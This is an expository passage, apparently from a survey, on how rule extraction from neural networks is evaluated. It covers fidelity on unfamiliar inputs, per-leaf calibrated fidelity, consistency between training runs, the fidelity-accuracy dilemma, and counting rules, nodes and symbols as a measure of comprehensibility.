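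### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Without a proof, agreement on familiar inputs may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this with small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained the transformers on strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting, and tested whether the networks could predict the right closing bracket. They then simplified the networks' attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier symbol influences the prediction.

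One simplification reduced the vectors used in attention to a few dimensions. Another replaced each vector with the nearest of a limited set of typical vectors, a technique that Friedman and colleagues trace to earlier work on extracting rules from recurrent networks. With only four dimensions, the compressed model made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose bracket patterns had appeared in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the compressed model often made different predictions, so anyone who relied on it would have underestimated the original.

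A third simplification, which directed all attention to the single highest-scoring symbol, was misleading in the opposite direction. It matched the original model well on unfamiliar patterns, but on strings nested more deeply than any in training, it was slightly more accurate than the original, which was about 75% accurate. A simplification's fidelity can therefore hold for one kind of new input but not another.

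Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Compressed versions matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, though deeper nesting within Java made no noticeable difference. The gap was largest when the model had to complete a word that had appeared earlier. In the worst case, compressing one attention component reduced agreement on such words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the unseen languages.

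The models were small, and the experiments simplified one component at a time. Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplifying several together might widen the gap, while fitting the simplification to more varied data might narrow it. Fidelity can also rise on new inputs. Craven's elevator tree, extracted from downward traffic alone, agreed with its network slightly more often when passengers also travelled up.

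Eshbaugh (2025) found in *Faithful to What?* that fidelity can hold when inputs shift in one direction but drop when they shift in the other. The experiment used a linear formula to imitate a network that predicted California house prices, with training data from the middle 80% of incomes. Because the predictions are numbers, Eshbaugh measured fidelity as R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between the two sets of predictions to the variance of the network's predictions. R² was about 0.65 for the middle group and the top 10% of incomes, but 0.289 for the bottom 10%. Part of this drop may come from the measure itself, since R² falls when the network's predictions vary less, even if the formula's errors stay the same size.

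A related problem affects the search for circuits, small parts of a network that researchers believe produce a particular behaviour. Researchers score a circuit by replacing the activity of the rest of the network and checking how closely the output still matches the original. They call this score faithfulness, but because it compares outputs, it is closer to what rule-extraction researchers called fidelity. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size found by the same method, to see whether the one with the better score also performed better on held-out cases. In one group of circuits, the one with the better score performed worse in 24.4% of comparisons when the replacement activity was resampled, and in 46.2% when it was an average, which is not much better than choosing at random. The circuits and their held-out performance were the same in both tests, so the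 choice of replacement activity alone made the score much less useful.

### A fidelity estimate for each leaf

An overall fidelity score also doesn't show which parts of a tree to rely on. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, addressed this by attaching a fidelity estimate to each leaf. The obvious estimate is the share of training examples in the leaf for which the network gave the leaf's answer. This tends to be too high because the tree was grown to fit those examples. Across 25 two-class data sets, it exceeded the fidelity measured on test cases by an average of six percentage points. On a sonar data set, where fidelity was only 71.5%, it was 19 points too high.

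To correct the estimates, Johansson and colleagues set aside a third of the training data, which they used for neither the network nor the tree. They then applied Venn-Abers prediction. This method adds each new case to the reserved data with each of the network's two possible answers in turn, and each time refits the relation between the tree's estimates and the network's answers. The two fits produce two probabilities, which form the ends of an interval. When few reserved cases resemble the new one, the added case has more influence and the interval is wider.

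After this correction, the estimates were less than one point too low on average. Average fidelity hardly changed (88.3% without the correction and 88.2% with it), so the benefit is a better account of where the tree matches the network, and the match itself is no closer. The correction reduced the calibration error on 22 of the 25 data sets. (The paper's text mentions two exceptions, but its table contains three.)

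The paper's main example is a network that predicts whether a molecule will inhibit an enzyme involved in breaking down drugs. One leaf of the extracted tree predicts no inhibition for molecules below a certain logP, a measure of how a molecule divides between oil and water. This leaf's fidelity interval is 96.1% to 100%. Another leaf has an interval of 45.1% to 65.6%, and Johansson and colleagues label it "indecisive". A chemist could use the first leaf as a description of the network and disregard the second. With only an average for the whole tree, the chemist could not tell which leaf to use.

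The intervals assume that new cases come from the same source as the reserved data, so they do not cover the kind of change that Friedman and colleagues studied. The check on the 25 data sets was also coarse. For each data set, the measured fidelity fell within the average interval, which does not show that the interval in every leaf was right.

### Consistency between training runs

Retraining a network from different random starting weights usually produces a somewhat different network, and the rules extracted from it may differ too. Andrews and colleagues call rule sets from different training runs consistent if they classify unseen cases the same way, so two rule sets can be consistent even if they have no rule in common.

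It can be calculated as the share of unseen inputs on which two rule sets agree, but a low figure has more than one possible cause. Suppose that rule sets R1 and R2 come from networks N1 and N2, with fidelities F1 and F2, and that the networks agree with each other on a share A of the same inputs. The rule sets can disagree only where at least one of these three agreements fails, so

disagreement between R1 and R2 ≤ (1 − F1) + (1 − A) + (1 − F2)

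If two rule sets each have 95% fidelity to their networks and the networks agree on 92% of inputs, the rule sets can disagree on at most 18%. If both rule sets come from the same network, the limit is 10%. High fidelity therefore limits how much rule sets extracted from one network can disagree, and any disagreement beyond that limit must come from differences between networks. An exact method such as NN2Rules produces rule lists that agree with each other exactly as often as the networks do.

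None of the experiments described so far included a consistency score, although Johansson, König and Niklasson (2007), in *Inconsistency*, call consistency a frequently used criterion. One likely reason is the extra work of training several networks and extracting rules from each. Another is that ordinary ten-fold cross-validation leaves each case unseen by only one network, so no two rule sets can be compared on the same unseen cases. A researcher needs either a separate test set or several rounds of cross-validation. Towell and Shavlik's ten rounds would have been suitable, since each round left every sequence unseen by one network.

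Johansson, König and Niklasson define consistency differently, requiring a method to produce similar rules every time it is applied to the same problem. This is stricter than requiring agreement on unseen cases, because the rules themselves must be similar. Methods based on evolutionary algorithms, which improve rule sets through random variation and selection, do not meet this requirement. Critics regarded this as the methods' main drawback, but Johansson and colleagues reply that consistency is overvalued.

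There is a good case for their view. If two rule sets are equally short and agree with the network equally often, there is no basis for calling either one the correct description of it, and a reader of both may notice a regularity that one leaves out. A method that always returned the same rule set would hide the alternatives, and its choice would be no better justified. Several different trees can also be useful together, because the share that vote for a class gives a rough estimate of its probability.

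The case is weaker when a reader draws a conclusion from a particular rule. If some of Towell and Shavlik's runs had kept the conformation requirement for promoters and others had dropped it with equal fidelity, the requirement's absence from one rule set would have been much weaker evidence against the biological hypothesis. Readers can learn from the variation between rule sets if they see several of them, but they may be misled if they see only one and treat each rule as a finding.

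More recent work on circuits treats this kind of variation as a defect. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a procedure that works with any circuit-finding method and guarantees a degree of robustness to changes in the data set used for the search. In tests with four such methods on image and language models, the procedure produced circuits that were smaller and performed better on unfamiliar data than those found without it. The guarantee concerns which components the search selects, so researchers still have to measure how well the circuit agrees with the full network on new inputs.

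## When fidelity and accuracy conflict, which should count?

Extraction simplifies a network, so the rules usually classify new cases somewhat less accurately than the network does. In Craven's thesis, TREPAN's trees were less accurate than their networks on all six classification tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on three. But Zhou lists six papers in which extracted rules classified new cases more accurately than the network they came from. Making such rules agree more closely with the network would probably make them less accurate.

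### Rules that beat their network

Towell and Shavlik found that MofN's rules made fewer mistakes than the networks on test sequences in the splice-junction task, though the difference was not statistically significant. In an earlier round of tests, the rules had also been more accurate than the networks on promoters.

Towell and Shavlik's explanation is overfitting. A network can learn accidental features of its training examples along with the real regularities, and these features cause errors on new cases. MofN averages similar weights and discards weak links, which may remove some of the accidental features. They reject the alternative explanation that m-of-n rules simply suit the task better, because a network can express any m-of-n rule and much else.

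The best of their three pieces of evidence comes from the promoter task. When they changed the training procedure to reduce overfitting, the networks improved and the rules stayed about as accurate as before, so the rules were no longer more accurate than the networks. This evidence is the best because they altered the suspected cause directly, though they did so on only one of the two tasks.

They also found that the gap between training accuracy and test accuracy was smaller for MofN's rules than for the networks. This is weaker evidence, because a small gap can also occur when rules fit both sets of examples poorly. SUBSET's rules had a small gap too, and they were less accurate on their training examples than the networks were on unseen ones. The remaining evidence is a parallel with pruning, the deletion of superfluous links and units from a network. Towell and Shavlik regard rule extraction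 as an extreme form of pruning. Pruning had improved test accuracy in other studies, and the researchers who used it generally credited reduced overfitting.

Their experiment on two artificial tasks, the MONKS problems, is more direct because the correct rules are known. Each problem has 432 possible cases described by six features, such as head shape and jacket colour. In one, a case belongs to the class if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. The other is the "exactly two of six conditions" problem from the first section. Towell and Shavlik introduced faults into the correct rules, for example by deleting a condition or adding a useless one, and built networks from the results. They then trained each network on a growing share of the cases until the network, MofN's rules and SUBSET's rules had each classified all 432 correctly.

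In all but one comparison, MofN's rules needed fewer training examples than the network. Whenever the rules solved the whole problem and the network did not, the network still got all its training examples right. Its mistakes on other cases came from the combined effect of many weak links, which MofN had removed. These comparisons leave out seven of the fifteen faulty versions of the harder problem, because the networks could not learn their training examples on them.

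A short set of rules defines the class in both MONKS problems, which favours any method that produces short rules. Alexander and Mozer mention evidence that symbolic descriptions can generalise more robustly, but they too limit this claim to "intrinsically symbolic domains". In such a domain, rules lose fidelity each time they correct one of the network's errors, so completely accurate rules score lower on fidelity than rules that copy an imperfect network exactly.

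### The exchange-rate tree

The currency network described earlier is a more ordinary case, because the rules and the network were about equally accurate. Andreas Weigend and colleagues had trained it to forecast the dollar–mark exchange rate from 69 daily indicators, only 20 of which still had any influence after training. To compare other methods with TREPAN's tree, Craven trained C4.5 and ID2-of-3 directly on the data, once with all 69 indicators and once with only those 20.

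| Method | Correct direction on the 216 test days |
|---|---|
| Network | 61.6% |
| TREPAN's tree | 60.6% |
| ID2-of-3, 69 indicators | 59.3% |
| ID2-of-3, 20 indicators | 57.4% |
| C4.5, 20 indicators | 54.6% |
| C4.5, 69 indicators | 52.8% |
| Repeat the previous day's direction | 52.8% |

None of the differences is significant at the usual 5% level, because 216 days is a small test. *Understanding Time-Series Networks*, an article about the same application, reasonably describes the tree as equal to the network in accuracy, since the percentages correspond to 131 and 133 correct days. If the tree's advantage over the other trees is real, it did not come only from knowing which indicators to use, because the network's 20 indicators helped C4.5 slightly but made ID2-of-3 slightly worse.

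The tree and the network were almost equally accurate, but with fidelity close to 80%, they gave different answers on about 42 of the 216 days. There are only two directions, so exactly one of them was right on each of those days. Since the network was right on two more days overall, it must have been right on about 22 of the 42 and the tree on about 20. The tree therefore corrected about 20 of the network's 83 mistakes and made about 22 new ones. If it had copied the network perfectly, its accuracy would have risen by only one percentage point.

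A trader choosing between the two would have little reason to care about the low fidelity, but someone who used the tree to predict the network's output on a given day would be wrong about one day in five. Craven's procedure served both purposes. He chose the tree with the highest fidelity on a separate set of days, then compared its accuracy with that of C4.5 and ID2-of-3 trees he had chosen for accuracy.

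### Zhou's two goals

Zhou (2004) argues that researchers had confused two goals. His argument starts with an input that the network misclassifies. The rules can copy the network's answer and lose accuracy, or give the correct answer and lose fidelity. Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Rules that match the network on every input have exactly its accuracy, so any rules that were more accurate than the network must become less accurate to reach 100% fidelity.

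Zhou had encountered this problem in his own work on REFNE (Zhou, Jiang and Chen, 2003), a method for extracting rules from an ensemble, which is a group of networks that jointly classify each case. REFNE uses the ensemble to generate artificial cases and extracts rules from those. Some settings produced rules that had good fidelity and explained the ensemble well, while others produced rules that predicted new cases better than the ensemble itself. Zhou's later summary rates the first configuration "high" on fidelity and "moderate" on accuracy, and the second "moderate" on fidelity and "high" on accuracy. The summary contains no percentages, so it shows that a choice had to be made but not how much fidelity or accuracy was lost either way.

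Which set of criteria is better depends on what the rules are for. Zhou distinguishes rule extraction *using* neural networks, which uses the network only to get an accurate classifier that people can read, from rule extraction *for* neural networks, which aims to understand a particular network. He would judge both by consistency and comprehensibility, adding only accuracy for the first and only fidelity for the second. For the second purpose, he considers it undesirable for the rules to be more accurate than the network, because they then fail to show how it works.

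Zhou considers the readable classifier the main goal. He reasons that people use neural networks because they are more accurate on some problems, and that where another technique is more accurate, people should use that instead. This makes a direct learner such as C4.5 the natural competitor for extracted rules. Splice junctions are the task on which MofN's rules beat their network, but Towell and Shavlik found no statistically significant difference there between C4.5 and either the rules or the networks, so there was little need to train a network.

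Craven's results support extraction more strongly, partly because he selected tasks on which networks outperform trees. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than those of both C4.5 and ID2-of-3 on five of the six tasks, and significantly more accurate on three. On the sixth, NETtalk, ID2-of-3 was significantly more accurate than TREPAN, which Craven attributes mainly to the size limit on TREPAN's trees. For someone who wants a classifier, these accuracy comparisons are what matter, and TREPAN's fidelity of 91.0% on NETtalk does not make up for being less accurate than a tree learned directly from the data.

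Some of the motives described in the first section are harder to classify. A biologist who wants to know whether the conformation requirement matters for promoters is asking about DNA, so the rules' accuracy matters more than their resemblance to any one network. Transferring knowledge from one learning system to another would fall partly on each side of Zhou's scheme, because a recipient who wants a good classifier would prefer the rules without the network's mistakes.

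### How large is the conflict?

The dilemma arises only on inputs that the network gets wrong. Where the network is right, agreeing with it and being correct are the same thing. If both scores come from the same test cases, the difference between them is therefore

fidelity − accuracy of the rules = c − k

where c is the share of all inputs on which the rules copy a mistake by the network, and k is the share on which they correct one. Neither share can exceed the network's error rate, so the two scores can never be further apart than that rate. For a network that is 95% accurate, the largest possible difference is five points. For the much less accurate telephone-fault networks it is 34.7 points, and the two scores of TREPAN's tree were in fact 26 points apart. The choice of score thus has the largest effect on the result when the network is often wrong.

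Zhou's example also assumes that everything else about the rules stays fixed. Rules that are too simple to follow the network closely will disagree with it on many inputs that it classifies correctly. A better rule set raises both fidelity and accuracy each time it removes one of these disagreements. TREPAN's first promoter tree disagreed with its network on 14.3% of inputs. By the calculation in the earlier section, the network was right on nearly 9% of all inputs where the tree was wrong, and the tree was right on nearly 6% where the network was wrong, so more than half of the disagreement could have been removed without lowering accuracy.

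Craven's two rounds of TREPAN experiments, the second of which allowed larger trees, show what happened in practice.

| Task | Fidelity, first round | Fidelity, second round | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 95.9% | 96.8% | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 96.0% | 81.8% | 83.2% |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 89.1% | 87.6% | 87.4% |

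Fidelity and accuracy rose together on three of the four tasks. On promoters, fidelity rose by 3.4 points but accuracy fell by 0.2. The tree agreed with the network on a further 1.6% of inputs where the network was right, but also on a further 1.8% where it was wrong. The drop in accuracy amounts to one sequence out of 468 and means nothing by itself. Still, agreement on about 16 more sequences produced no gain in accuracy, as Zhou's argument predicts.

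Zhou says only that high fidelity and high accuracy are incompatible "in certain situations", and these results suggest which ones. While the rules are crude, improving them tends to raise both fidelity and accuracy. The two conflict seriously once most of the remaining disagreements between the rules and the network are on cases the network gets wrong.

Zhou's recommendation to leave one score out of the evaluation is harder to defend. A researcher can choose rules by one score, avoiding a compromise between fidelity and accuracy that may suit nobody, and still publish both scores. Someone who wants to understand a network has good reason to ask how accurate the rules are, because the earlier calculation of how many mistakes the rules share with the network depends on it. Readers also need to know the rules' accuracy to apply Zhou's warning about rules that outperform their network.

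### When the network controls something

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, applies Zhou's argument to agents, such as Crites and Barto's elevator controller, which act repeatedly in an environment and so influence which situations they face next. No list of correct actions exists for such systems, so Bewley replaces accuracy with expected value, the average long-run reward that a set of rules earns when used to choose the actions.

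Fidelity then has several meanings. A researcher can compare the rules with the original agent in the situations the agent encounters (as Craven did with the elevators), in those that arise when the rules are in control, or in a selection of especially important ones. These comparisons can give different results because one different action leads to a different next situation, and the situations the two controllers face gradually diverge. Expected value can't replace any of these comparisons, since two controllers can earn the same reward while behaving quite differently.

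The limit derived above no longer applies, because reward is not a count of correct answers on a shared set of cases. In one of Bewley's examples, from his earlier work with colleagues, decision trees imitated car-driving programs. The largest trees scored over 99.9% on unseen test data, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as effective at avoiding crashes. In another, Coppens and colleagues (2019) trained a tree to imitate an agent that played a Mario game. The tree's average reward levelled off about 30% below the agent's, and deepening the tree from six levels to seven, which doubled its size, brought no improvement.

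Bewley argues that there is "no coherent halfway point" between building a readable agent and interpreting an opaque one, and that researchers often train for one purpose and evaluate for the other. He criticises Bastani and colleagues (2018) for this. They trained a tree on situations that the tree itself encountered, which improved its reward, and then analysed the tree to prove that the original agent was stable and robust. Bewley doubts these conclusions because the original agent may encounter different situations. The proofs would be more useful if the tree were put in control, since they would then apply to the system in use.

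### Does an imperfect explanation have any use?

In 2019, Cynthia Rudin objected to the whole project of explaining a black box with a second model. She argued that an explanation with perfect fidelity would make the black box unnecessary, because it could do the same job, while an explanation with less would be wrong somewhere. Bewley cites Rudin when he suggests that removing the black box entirely may be the right result for high-stakes decisions.

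The first half of the objection is correct for very small networks. Three rules reproduce the five-input network from the first section, so anyone with the rules could delete the network. For larger networks, an exact set of rules may be unreadable. NN2Rules needed 12,802 rules to describe when a small income network outputs "yes". A bank could replace the network with that list, but nobody could read the list either. So a readable explanation of a larger network will usually have imperfect fidelity, and most of the dispute concerns the second half of the objection.

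One reply is that an approximation can be useful if its error is stated. Engineers and scientists rely on approximate models, but they need to know where the models fail, and they cannot learn this from an average fidelity of 90%. Craven's elevator graphs and Johansson and colleagues' leaf-by-leaf intervals both provide that information. Bewley likewise says that uncertainties in the approximation should be made explicit, "rather than hidden or resolved away".

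Another reply is that an auditor may be unable to replace a system already in use, such as a hospital's diagnostic network, but still need to find out what it does, including its mistakes. A separate, readable model with better accuracy would not help, because it would lack the network's faults. Bewley compares the extracted model to a scientific instrument for examining the black box and revealing its flaws and biases. The auditor can also run any patient's case through both the network and the rules. If the answers differ, the rules cannot explain that decision. Agreement rules out this most obvious kind of error, but the network may still have reached its answer in another way.

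These replies are much weaker when the system's owner can choose a different model and a readable one performs about as well. On the heart-disease task in Craven's thesis, the network was right for 84.5% of patients and TREPAN's tree for 83.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. C4.5, trained directly on the same data, was right for 74.6%. A hospital with those results could extract the tree from the network and use it instead. This would satisfy Rudin's demand for a readable model, and the tree's 96.0% fidelity to the discarded network would no longer matter.

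## How was comprehensibility scored by counting?

A program can calculate fidelity and accuracy because each compares two sets of answers. Comprehensibility depends on the reader, but rule-extraction researchers in the 1990s seldom involved readers. They instead measured syntactic complexity, the amount of notation in a rule set or tree, and assumed that less notation made it easier to understand. Craven and Shavlik say they took this approach because the comprehensibility of a tree is "problematic to measure".

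For rule sets, researchers counted the rules, the antecedents in all the rules together, or the average number of antecedents per rule. For trees, they counted internal nodes or symbols. A symbol is one condition listed in a test, so an ordinary test adds one symbol and an m-of-n test adds n. These counts can differ even between descriptions that are logically identical, such as these four of the five-input network from the first section:

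| Description | Rules or nodes | Antecedents or symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Plain "and" rules | 3 rules | 9 |
| One rule: x1 and at least two of {x2, x3, not x5} | 1 rule | 4 |
| Tree with single-feature tests | 6 nodes | 6 |
| Tree that tests x1, then 2-of-{x2, x3, not x5} | 2 nodes | 4 |

In *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, Setiono and Liu (1995) measured comprehensibility by the number of rules and the average number of conditions per rule. Their extracted rules were comparable to those of decision trees on both measures and on accuracy, and they concluded that such rules make a network understandable. The two measures are most useful together, because their product is the total number of conditions, whereas the average alone can fall when a method adds many short rules.

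### Whole rule sets and single rules

Towell and Shavlik assessed comprehensibility at two levels. They first counted the rules and antecedents in each rule set, since a very long list is hard to understand even if each rule is clear. They then read individual rules to see whether each one was meaningful.

SUBSET did badly at the first level. It produced 322 rules with 1,582 antecedents on promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 antecedents on splice junctions. MofN's rule sets had fewer rules than the biological rules that Towell and Shavlik started from, and about as many antecedents. There were only 14 biological rules for promoters, so SUBSET produced more than 20 times as many rules as MofN on that problem.

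MofN's individual rules were slightly longer than SUBSET's, which averaged 4.9 antecedents for promoters and 2.9 for splice junctions. MofN's rules also contained more negated conditions, which psychologists had found harder to evaluate. Towell and Shavlik considered both methods' rules well within the limits of human comprehension. They said that a single SUBSET rule is often easier to understand than a single MofN rule, but that MofN's rule sets are usually easier as a whole.

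The MofN counts also leave something out. MofN's last step, which rewrites weighted sums as simpler rules, can increase the number of rules and repeat antecedents. Towell and Shavlik admit that their figures "blithely ignore these complications" and count the rules before this step. The example from the first section, a weighted sum over one group of four conditions and another of three, shows how much this can matter:

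| Form of the rule | Rules | Antecedents |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, as counted | 1 | 7 |
| After MofN's simplification | 3 | 14 |
| Plain "and" rules | 19 | 51 |

The 19 plain rules are the six pairs of conditions from the first group, the 12 combinations of one condition from the first group with two from the second, and the one rule that requires every condition in the second group.

Simplification could not have made MofN's rule sets as long as SUBSET's. MofN replaces a weighted sum with at most five rules, so its fewer than 14 promoter rules would become fewer than 70, far below SUBSET's 322. The comparison is less secure if MofN's rules must take the same plain form as SUBSET's. Towell and Shavlik acknowledge that this would greatly increase the number of MofN rules, but they do not say by how much.

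They faced a similar choice with LINUS, a program that gives C4.5 the conclusions of the biological rules as extra features. A condition such as "the site at minus 35 is present" could count as one antecedent or as all the antecedents behind it. They counted all the antecedents. If they had counted each such condition as one, LINUS's rule sets would have been about as small as C4.5's.

For the second level, Towell and Shavlik used both methods to extract rules from one network, which they had trained on all 106 promoter sequences. MofN produced nine rules. SUBSET's full output was too long to print, so they restricted its search much more tightly and printed the resulting 36 rules, which were wrong on about 25% of the training examples. (A note under the printed rules calls the 75% a test-set accuracy, but no sequences were left for a test set.) SUBSET's poor results on size and readability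 therefore came from different rule sets, and the one judged for readability was much shorter and less accurate.

Reading the rules showed patterns that counting them could not. In one MofN rule for the minus-10 site, a T at a certain position is strong evidence for the site, while a C or G there rules it out. Three of SUBSET's rules together expressed a single 2-of-3 condition, and its 12 rules for the minus-10 site were roughly a 3-of-7 condition. But the readers were Towell and Shavlik, who knew the biology and had designed MofN to look for such patterns.

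### Nodes and symbols in TREPAN's trees

Craven and Shavlik counted both nodes and symbols. Their averages for the four tasks were:

| Task | TREPAN nodes | TREPAN symbols | ID2-of-3 nodes | ID2-of-3 symbols | C4.5 nodes | C4.5 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 10.0 | 36.0 | 66.0 | 455.3 | 155.0 | 155.0 |
| Voting | 11.2 | 20.8 | 19.2 | 77.3 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| Heart disease | 11.8 | 20.8 | 15.7 | 48.8 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
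| Promoters | 9.2 | 23.8 | 12.6 | 47.5 | 11.2 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees have the fewest nodes on all four tasks, but C4.5's have the fewest symbols on three of them, with only a narrow lead on voting. On protein coding, ID2-of-3's trees have fewer than half as many nodes as C4.5's but nearly three times as many symbols, so the ranking of these two also depends on what is counted.

Craven and Shavlik conclude that TREPAN's trees are as comprehensible as those of the conventional algorithms. The protein-coding figures support this conclusion under either count. TREPAN's promoter trees have more than twice as many symbols as C4.5's, so the promoter figures support it only if one m-of-n test is about as easy to read as one ordinary test.

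In his thesis, Craven qualifies the assumption behind the counts, contending that simpler descriptions are better "for a given representation language" and other things being equal. Comparing TREPAN with ID2-of-3 meets his condition because both build trees with m-of-n tests, and TREPAN's trees are smaller by both counts on all four tasks. C4.5 uses only single-feature tests, so comparing its trees with TREPAN's requires deciding how many of those tests an m-of-n test is worth, which can't be determined from the table.

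The later TREPAN runs in the thesis show how far nodes and symbols can diverge. Fidelity rose on all four tasks, as described earlier, but the trees also changed in size:

| Task | Nodes, first round | Nodes, second round | Symbols, first round | Symbols, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 11.8 | 10.7 | 20.8 | 24.4 |
| Promoters | 9.2 | 11.7 | 23.8 | 105.5 |
| Protein coding | 10.0 | 9.0 | 36.0 | 70.5 |
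| Voting | 11.2 | 11.5 | 20.8 | 29.7 |

On promoters, TREPAN's new trees gained 3.4 points in fidelity but used more than four times as many symbols, and the average test grew from fewer than three conditions to nine. The new protein-coding trees had slightly fewer nodes but about twice as many symbols. Craven's improved version of ID2-of-3 had 13.2 nodes and 41.3 symbols on promoters, so TREPAN's promoter trees now had fewer nodes than the ID2-of-3 trees but many more symbols.

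Changing a single setting can have the same effect. Craven's version of ID2-of-3 adds a condition to an m-of-n test only if doing so makes a statistically significant difference to how the test divides the examples. When he removed this requirement, the average NETtalk tree shrank from 137 nodes to 66 but grew from 258 symbols to about 630, so a researcher who counted only nodes would have reported that the trees had become half as complex.

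Counting both nodes and symbols also helps catch errors. One table in the thesis gives an average of 109.9 symbols for the improved ID2-of-3's telephone-fault trees, and another gives 475.5. These trees averaged 215 nodes, and every node has at least one symbol, so the lower figure must be wrong.

On the exchange-rate task, counting nodes and counting symbols give the same ranking. TREPAN's tree has 5 nodes and 14 symbols, while the smallest tree from the other methods has 53 of each.

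### One test or 252 rules

The disagreement between counts grows quickly with the size of an m-of-n test. Under Craven and Shavlik's conventions, a 5-of-10 test is one node with ten symbols. Written as plain "and" rules, it needs a separate rule for every choice of five conditions from the ten:

10! / (5! × 5!) = 252 rules

252 × 5 = 1,260 antecedents

A tree with only single-feature tests would need 461 internal nodes, because a path can end only when five conditions have held or six have failed. So the same test could count as 1, 10, 252, 461 or 1,260.

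The best number for measuring difficulty probably depends on what the reader is doing. To classify one case by hand, a person checks up to ten conditions and keeps a tally, so ten is a reasonable measure of the work. Someone who wants to know when one particular condition changes the answer has to think about combinations of the other nine, so ten is probably too low. The symbol count is also ten for 5-of-10, 1-of-10 ("any of these") and 10-of-10 ("all of these"), so it cannot distinguish between them.

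Node counts have a similar problem even when every test is ordinary. A balanced tree with 15 internal nodes has 16 leaves, each reached by four tests, so it converts to 16 rules with a total of 64 antecedents. If the 15 nodes form a single chain, with a leaf hanging off each, the tree still converts to 16 rules, but they have 135 antecedents before any simplification.

Some properties that make a tree easier to read don't directly affect its node or symbol count. For example, TREPAN never uses the same feature in two m-of-n tests on one path. Craven restricted tests this way mainly to make artificial inputs easier to generate, but he notes that it also saves readers from working out how two overlapping tests interact. Two trees could have the same numbers of nodes and symbols even if only one followed this restriction.

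### The size limit

TREPAN's trees are small partly because the user sets a maximum size. In the first round of experiments the limit was 15 internal nodes, the size of a complete tree with four levels of tests. The averages in the table are below 15, so not every tree reached the limit, but none could have grown to the 155 nodes of C4.5's protein-coding trees. Craven and Shavlik set no such limit for C4.5 and ID2-of-3, but pruned those trees by an amount chosen through cross-validation.

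Craven and Shavlik reasonably capped the size of TREPAN's trees because some networks can be matched closely only by very large trees, and a user may prefer a rougher description that is short enough to read. But changing the cap can change both the fidelity and the size of a tree, so the two are not independent results.

For the thesis, Craven raised the limit to 31 nodes and had TREPAN return the tree in the growing sequence that agreed best with the network on examples he had set aside. In his plots of fidelity against tree size, fidelity on NETtalk kept rising as the tree grew, so any limit within the plotted range gave up some agreement with the network. Fidelity also rose with size on heart disease. On promoters and telephone faults, larger trees brought little improvement, so raising the limit further would mainly have added nodes.

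Craven suggests that decision trees may be poorly suited to the promoter networks, which give significant weight to many of the 57 DNA positions. His curves for that task also show why the number of nodes is an unreliable measure of comprehensibility. A TREPAN tree with a single m-of-n test agreed with the network more often than much larger trees that used only single-feature tests. Craven notes that a graph of fidelity against nodes does not control for the complexity of the tests.

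TREPAN expands the most promising node first, which turned out to matter mainly because it gives users more choice of tree size. Craven compared it with a version that added a whole level at a time and found no noticeable difference in fidelity. But a tree grown one level at a time can only have sizes such as 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 nodes, whereas TREPAN can also produce every size in between. A user can look at the curve of fidelity against size and stop where another node no longer seems worth reading.

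Publishing that curve is also the fairest way to compare extraction methods. If one method has 90% fidelity with ten nodes and another has 93% with thirty, we can't tell which would do better at the same size. Size should be counted in symbols as well as nodes if the methods' tests are written differently.

### Freitas's objections to size

Even a perfect count would measure only the form of a rule set. Craven begins his thesis with a broader standard that Ryszard Michalski proposed in 1983. Michalski wanted the results of machine learning to resemble the descriptions a human expert might produce from the same observations, in meaning as well as structure. Craven's experiments measure only the structure.

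In a 2014 position paper on comprehensible classification models, Alex Freitas argued against using size as the only measure of comprehensibility, partly because size ignores what the conditions mean to people who work in the field. For example, MofN's promoter rules use labels such as "minus 35". Replacing every label with one like "hidden unit 7" would make the rules much less useful to a biologist, but every count would stay the same. Familiarity can also help with difficult notation. Towell and Shavlik note that their "murky" weighted rules can be rewritten in a form close to the weight matrices that biologists already used.

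Freitas also recommended monotonicity constraints, which require a prediction to move in only one direction as a feature increases. Suppose a tree for approving loans accepts an applicant but would reject the same applicant if their income were higher. A loan officer would find this hard to understand or accept. Reversing the inequality that causes it would make the tree more sensible without changing its size.

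A monotonicity constraint is more appropriate for a model that will make decisions than for a description of an existing network. If the network rejects applicants for having higher incomes, a faithful rule set should show it. Forcing the rules to be monotonic would make them easier to accept but would hide the fault from an auditor. Zhou's distinction between the two purposes of extraction therefore applies to comprehensibility too.

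Another objection to counting is that a model can be too simple. An expert who knows that a diagnosis depends on several factors may distrust a model that uses only one, and may learn little from it. The extreme case is the rule "always no" from the section on fidelity, which would rank first on size alone.

These objections are convincing against size as the *only* measure, but counting is still useful. Better labels would not make NN2Rules' list of 12,802 rules readable, and a count can identify such cases in a fraction of a second. Counting also gives every researcher the same answer, provided they state what they counted, while experts' judgments may differ.

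Towell and Shavlik used the size of a rule set to judge whether it was potentially comprehensible, but thought somebody still had to read the rules. Deciding what size is too large also takes some judgment. They call SUBSET's sets of about 300 rules much less likely to be comprehensible than MofN's, but they also observe that many hand-written expert systems are larger.

The artificial MONKS problems gave Towell and Shavlik a better standard than "smaller is better" because, unlike in real tasks, the correct rules and their number of antecedents are known. The first problem has four correct rules with seven antecedents in total. MofN recovered exactly these rules in four of the five faulty versions that Towell and Shavlik tried. In the fifth, it added several useless antecedents, and the total above seven showed that something was wrong.

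### Coverage, overlap and readability scores

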